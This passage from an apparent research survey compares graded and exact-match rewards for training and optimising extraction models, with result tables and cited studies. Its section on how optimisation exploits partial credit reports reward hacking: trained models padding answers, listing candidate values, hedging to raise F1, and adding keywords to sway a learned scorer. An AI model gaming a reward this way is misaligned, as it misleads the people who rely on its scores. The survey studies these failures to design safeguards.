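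In one comparison, GPT-5 received either the score alone or the score with the top five corrections. In the other, the reward was either the full score or a simpler version that compared identifiers literally on the graph tasks and ignored order on the ordering tasks. The table shows the results for the larger Gemma model.

| Dataset | Full score, with corrections | Gain from corrections | Gain over simpler reward |
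|---|---|---|---|
| Invented organisations, readable values, large vocabulary | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Same, small vocabulary | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Invented organisations, coded values, large vocabulary | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Same, small vocabulary | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| SciERC (computer science abstracts) | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| BioRED (biomedical abstracts) | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Bio AMR (sentence meanings as graphs) | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
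| Sorting facts, sort key stated | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Sorting facts, sort key hidden | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| NATURAL PLAN (trip plans) | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| ROCStories (scrambled stories) | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Corrections helped most when the score alone wasn't enough to identify the error. In the coded datasets, for example, the gold value for "engineer" in the text is "T07", and a correction can include that code. Part of the gain therefore came from showing GPT-5 some gold values, not from better scoring. Corrections made no difference on the ordering tasks. On BioRED, they barely helped the larger Gemma but raised the smaller one's score from 0.26 to 0.41.

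Translating identifiers made almost no difference on SciERC and BioRED, where most entities can already be distinguished by name. The gain was larger on Bio AMR, at 0.11, when GPT-5 received only the score.

Drchal used the full score both to guide the search and to measure the result, which favours it over the simpler reward. Drchal therefore also checked the real datasets with their usual metrics, and the results mostly agreed. On Bio AMR, translating identifiers raised the usual metric by only 0.03, which is within the noise.

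Drchal used exact match to measure the final results on the trip plans and stories, but not as a reward. In a separate test of scoring rules, exact match gave 0 to every shuffled list, while the library's ordered score fell from 0.74 after one swap of neighbours to 0.54 at a distance of four swaps. The GEPA experiments compared only graded rewards, so they can't show that partial credit is a better reward than exact match. Exact match might have worked as a reward on some of these tasks, since the larger Gemma ended up getting about 63% of trip plans and 65% of stories entirely right.

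### Graded and strict rewards in reinforcement learning

*STAR* (Ni, Pu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares an all-or-nothing reward with a graded one for training a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The task is function calling, where a model fills in the arguments of a function that a program will run. The graded reward measures word overlap for text arguments but requires numbers to match exactly, and any format error earns −1.

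On the BFCL benchmark, the model scored 51.1 when trained with the all-or-nothing reward and 51.7 with the graded one. On ACEBench, which requires a different output format from the training data, it scored 35.7 with the all-or-nothing reward and 53.0 with the graded one. It had scored 39.0 there before reinforcement learning, so the all-or-nothing reward made it worse. Ni and colleagues think this reward penalised correct calls that were written differently.

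Partial-credit rewards have also outperformed exact-match rewards on other tasks. *SWE-RL* (2025) trains a model to repair code. Its exact-match reward was still close to zero at the end of training, and a similarity reward produced better repairs. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) reports consistent gains over exact match on free-form answers, across datasets and model sizes.

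The closest test in extraction itself is *EAGER* (Adjali, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to extract events, starting with a strict reward for F1 and valid format. Adding partial credit for nearly correct spans raised average F1 over seven datasets from 27.4 to 29.0. F1 rose by 4 to 5 points on two datasets and changed by between −0.2 and 1.3 points on the other five. Adding three more rewards, for staying within the source text, not returning too much and not returning too little, raised the average to 30.8.

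The starting reward already gave records partial credit, because F1 rises with each correct item, and this may be why finer grading added so little. Adjali and colleagues gained more by giving each output in a group a prompt with different irrelevant event types, so that the rewards in a group differed more often. Without this change, the extra rewards didn't help: average F1 was 23.6 with the two basic rewards and 22.5 with all six.

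Other studies show that graded rewards can work but don't isolate their effect. *Extract-0* (2025) trained a document extractor on field similarity and reports a 35% improvement, from a mean reward of 0.488 to 0.661. The 0.661 is a peak, and the moving average settled at 0.58 to 0.59. In *The Answer Lies Within* (2025), on relation extraction, a Qwen model made no progress when rewarded only for accuracy but improved steadily when also rewarded for keywords. Phi-4 improved in both cases. In *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026), the graded reward for turning charts into JSON fell during training, from 0.867 to 0.796.

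Some of the improvement from such training is in output format. In *AnchorCredit* (2026), standard GRPO raised a dialogue tracker's joint goal accuracy from 5.8% to 75.3%, but about 90% of the untrained model's outputs had failed the format checks. The paper's own method, which changes how rewards apply to parts of an output, reached 81.3%. *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) gives no reward for output that doesn't parse as JSON and partial credit for the content of valid output.

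These comparisons mostly involve small models or tasks that the model rarely gets entirely right. GPT-6 Astra got 59 of 100 documents entirely right in *ExtractBench Pro*, so an all-or-nothing reward would often distinguish between its outputs.

### How optimisation exploits partial credit

Suppose the gold answer is "Blue Door" and a model returns "Blue Door, Red Lion or Old Mill". A substring rule and token recall (the share of gold words that appear in the output) both give this full marks. Token F1 gives it 0.44.

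*ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains models to answer questions by searching, describes this kind of exploitation. Under a reward it calls exact match, the model wrote very long answers to increase the chance of including the right one. That strategy can raise the reward only if the rule accepts answers that contain the gold string. The paper gives no figures for the effect, but it switched to F1 to address the problem. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) still rewards answers by substring match, alongside other rewards for the steps that lead to them.

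F1 can also reward hedging. If the correct value is equally likely to be Boston or Denver, naming one scores 0.50 on average, while naming both always scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. A booking program can't use "Boston Denver", so an output with two values should score zero when the slot takes only one.

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, measured the damage from a recall reward, also for question answering. Their model padded its answers with irrelevant text. When they added a length penalty, the model listed candidate answers instead. The penalty starts only when an answer is more than eight times as long as the gold answer, which helps explain the lists. If the gold answer has two words, the model can write sixteen without penalty.

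Training with a model judge as the reward scored 34.7 points higher than training with recall, and 19.5 points higher than training with recall and the penalty. But Qwen2.5-72B was the judge in both training and this evaluation, which favours the system trained on its judgements.

*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trained a model to cite the smallest set of features that justifies a decision. The first reward gave more weight to recall than to precision. Within 25 training steps, the reward rose by 0.012, while the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33% and the average number of unnecessary features rose from 0.5 to 2.0. The program that checked the answers made no errors, so the reward's weighting was at fault. With a revised reward that penalized each unnecessary feature, the trained model gave minimal answers in 56% of held-out cases.

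In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names emotions listed many words because extra synonyms weren't penalized and each new word might match. The remedy there too was length penalties. But penalties can make a system too cautious. In *EAGER*, every added reward reduced the number of invented event participants but increased the number of missing ones by 430 to 2,422.

Phrasing can also influence a learned scorer. *CoRe* (2026) trained a model to rewrite video searches, using a relevance model's score as the reward. The rewriter learned to add clauses that mentioned several possible intentions, because the relevance model slightly favoured texts with more matching keywords. The task was search rather than extraction, and the relevance model is not a prompted judge like the one in RAEE. None of these studies measures how much a model can raise a judge's score for a wrong slot value by rewording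 it.

### Optimising on one score and reporting another

One safeguard is to optimise on a graded score and also report a strict one that the optimiser never uses. On SciERC and BioRED, when GPT-5 received only the graded score, the larger Gemma extractor reached graded scores of 0.28 and 0.30. Its strict relation F1, which requires the subject, relation type and object all to be correct, was 0.000 on both. The graded score alone would have suggested that the extractor partly worked, although the extractor was useless to anyone who needed complete relations. When GPT-5 also received corrections, the extractor returned some complete relations.

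The strict score should compare normalised values. If the graded score rises while the strict one stays flat, the system may be getting closer to the right values or only imitating their wording. If the strict score falls, as it did within 25 steps in *Procedure without Judgment*, the model is probably exploiting the reward.

Training can also combine the two kinds of score. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* found that averaging a graded reward with a rule-based one generally worked better than using either alone. *SCRIBES* (2025) trains a web extractor on fuzzy F1 because it takes little compute, using it as a stand-in for an F1 that relies on a model judge. Earlier work found that the judged score agreed with people 95% of the time.

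A team that repeatedly uses a score to choose between prompts or model versions is optimizing for that score, even if the score is strict. The final figure should therefore come from documents the team did not use to make those choices.
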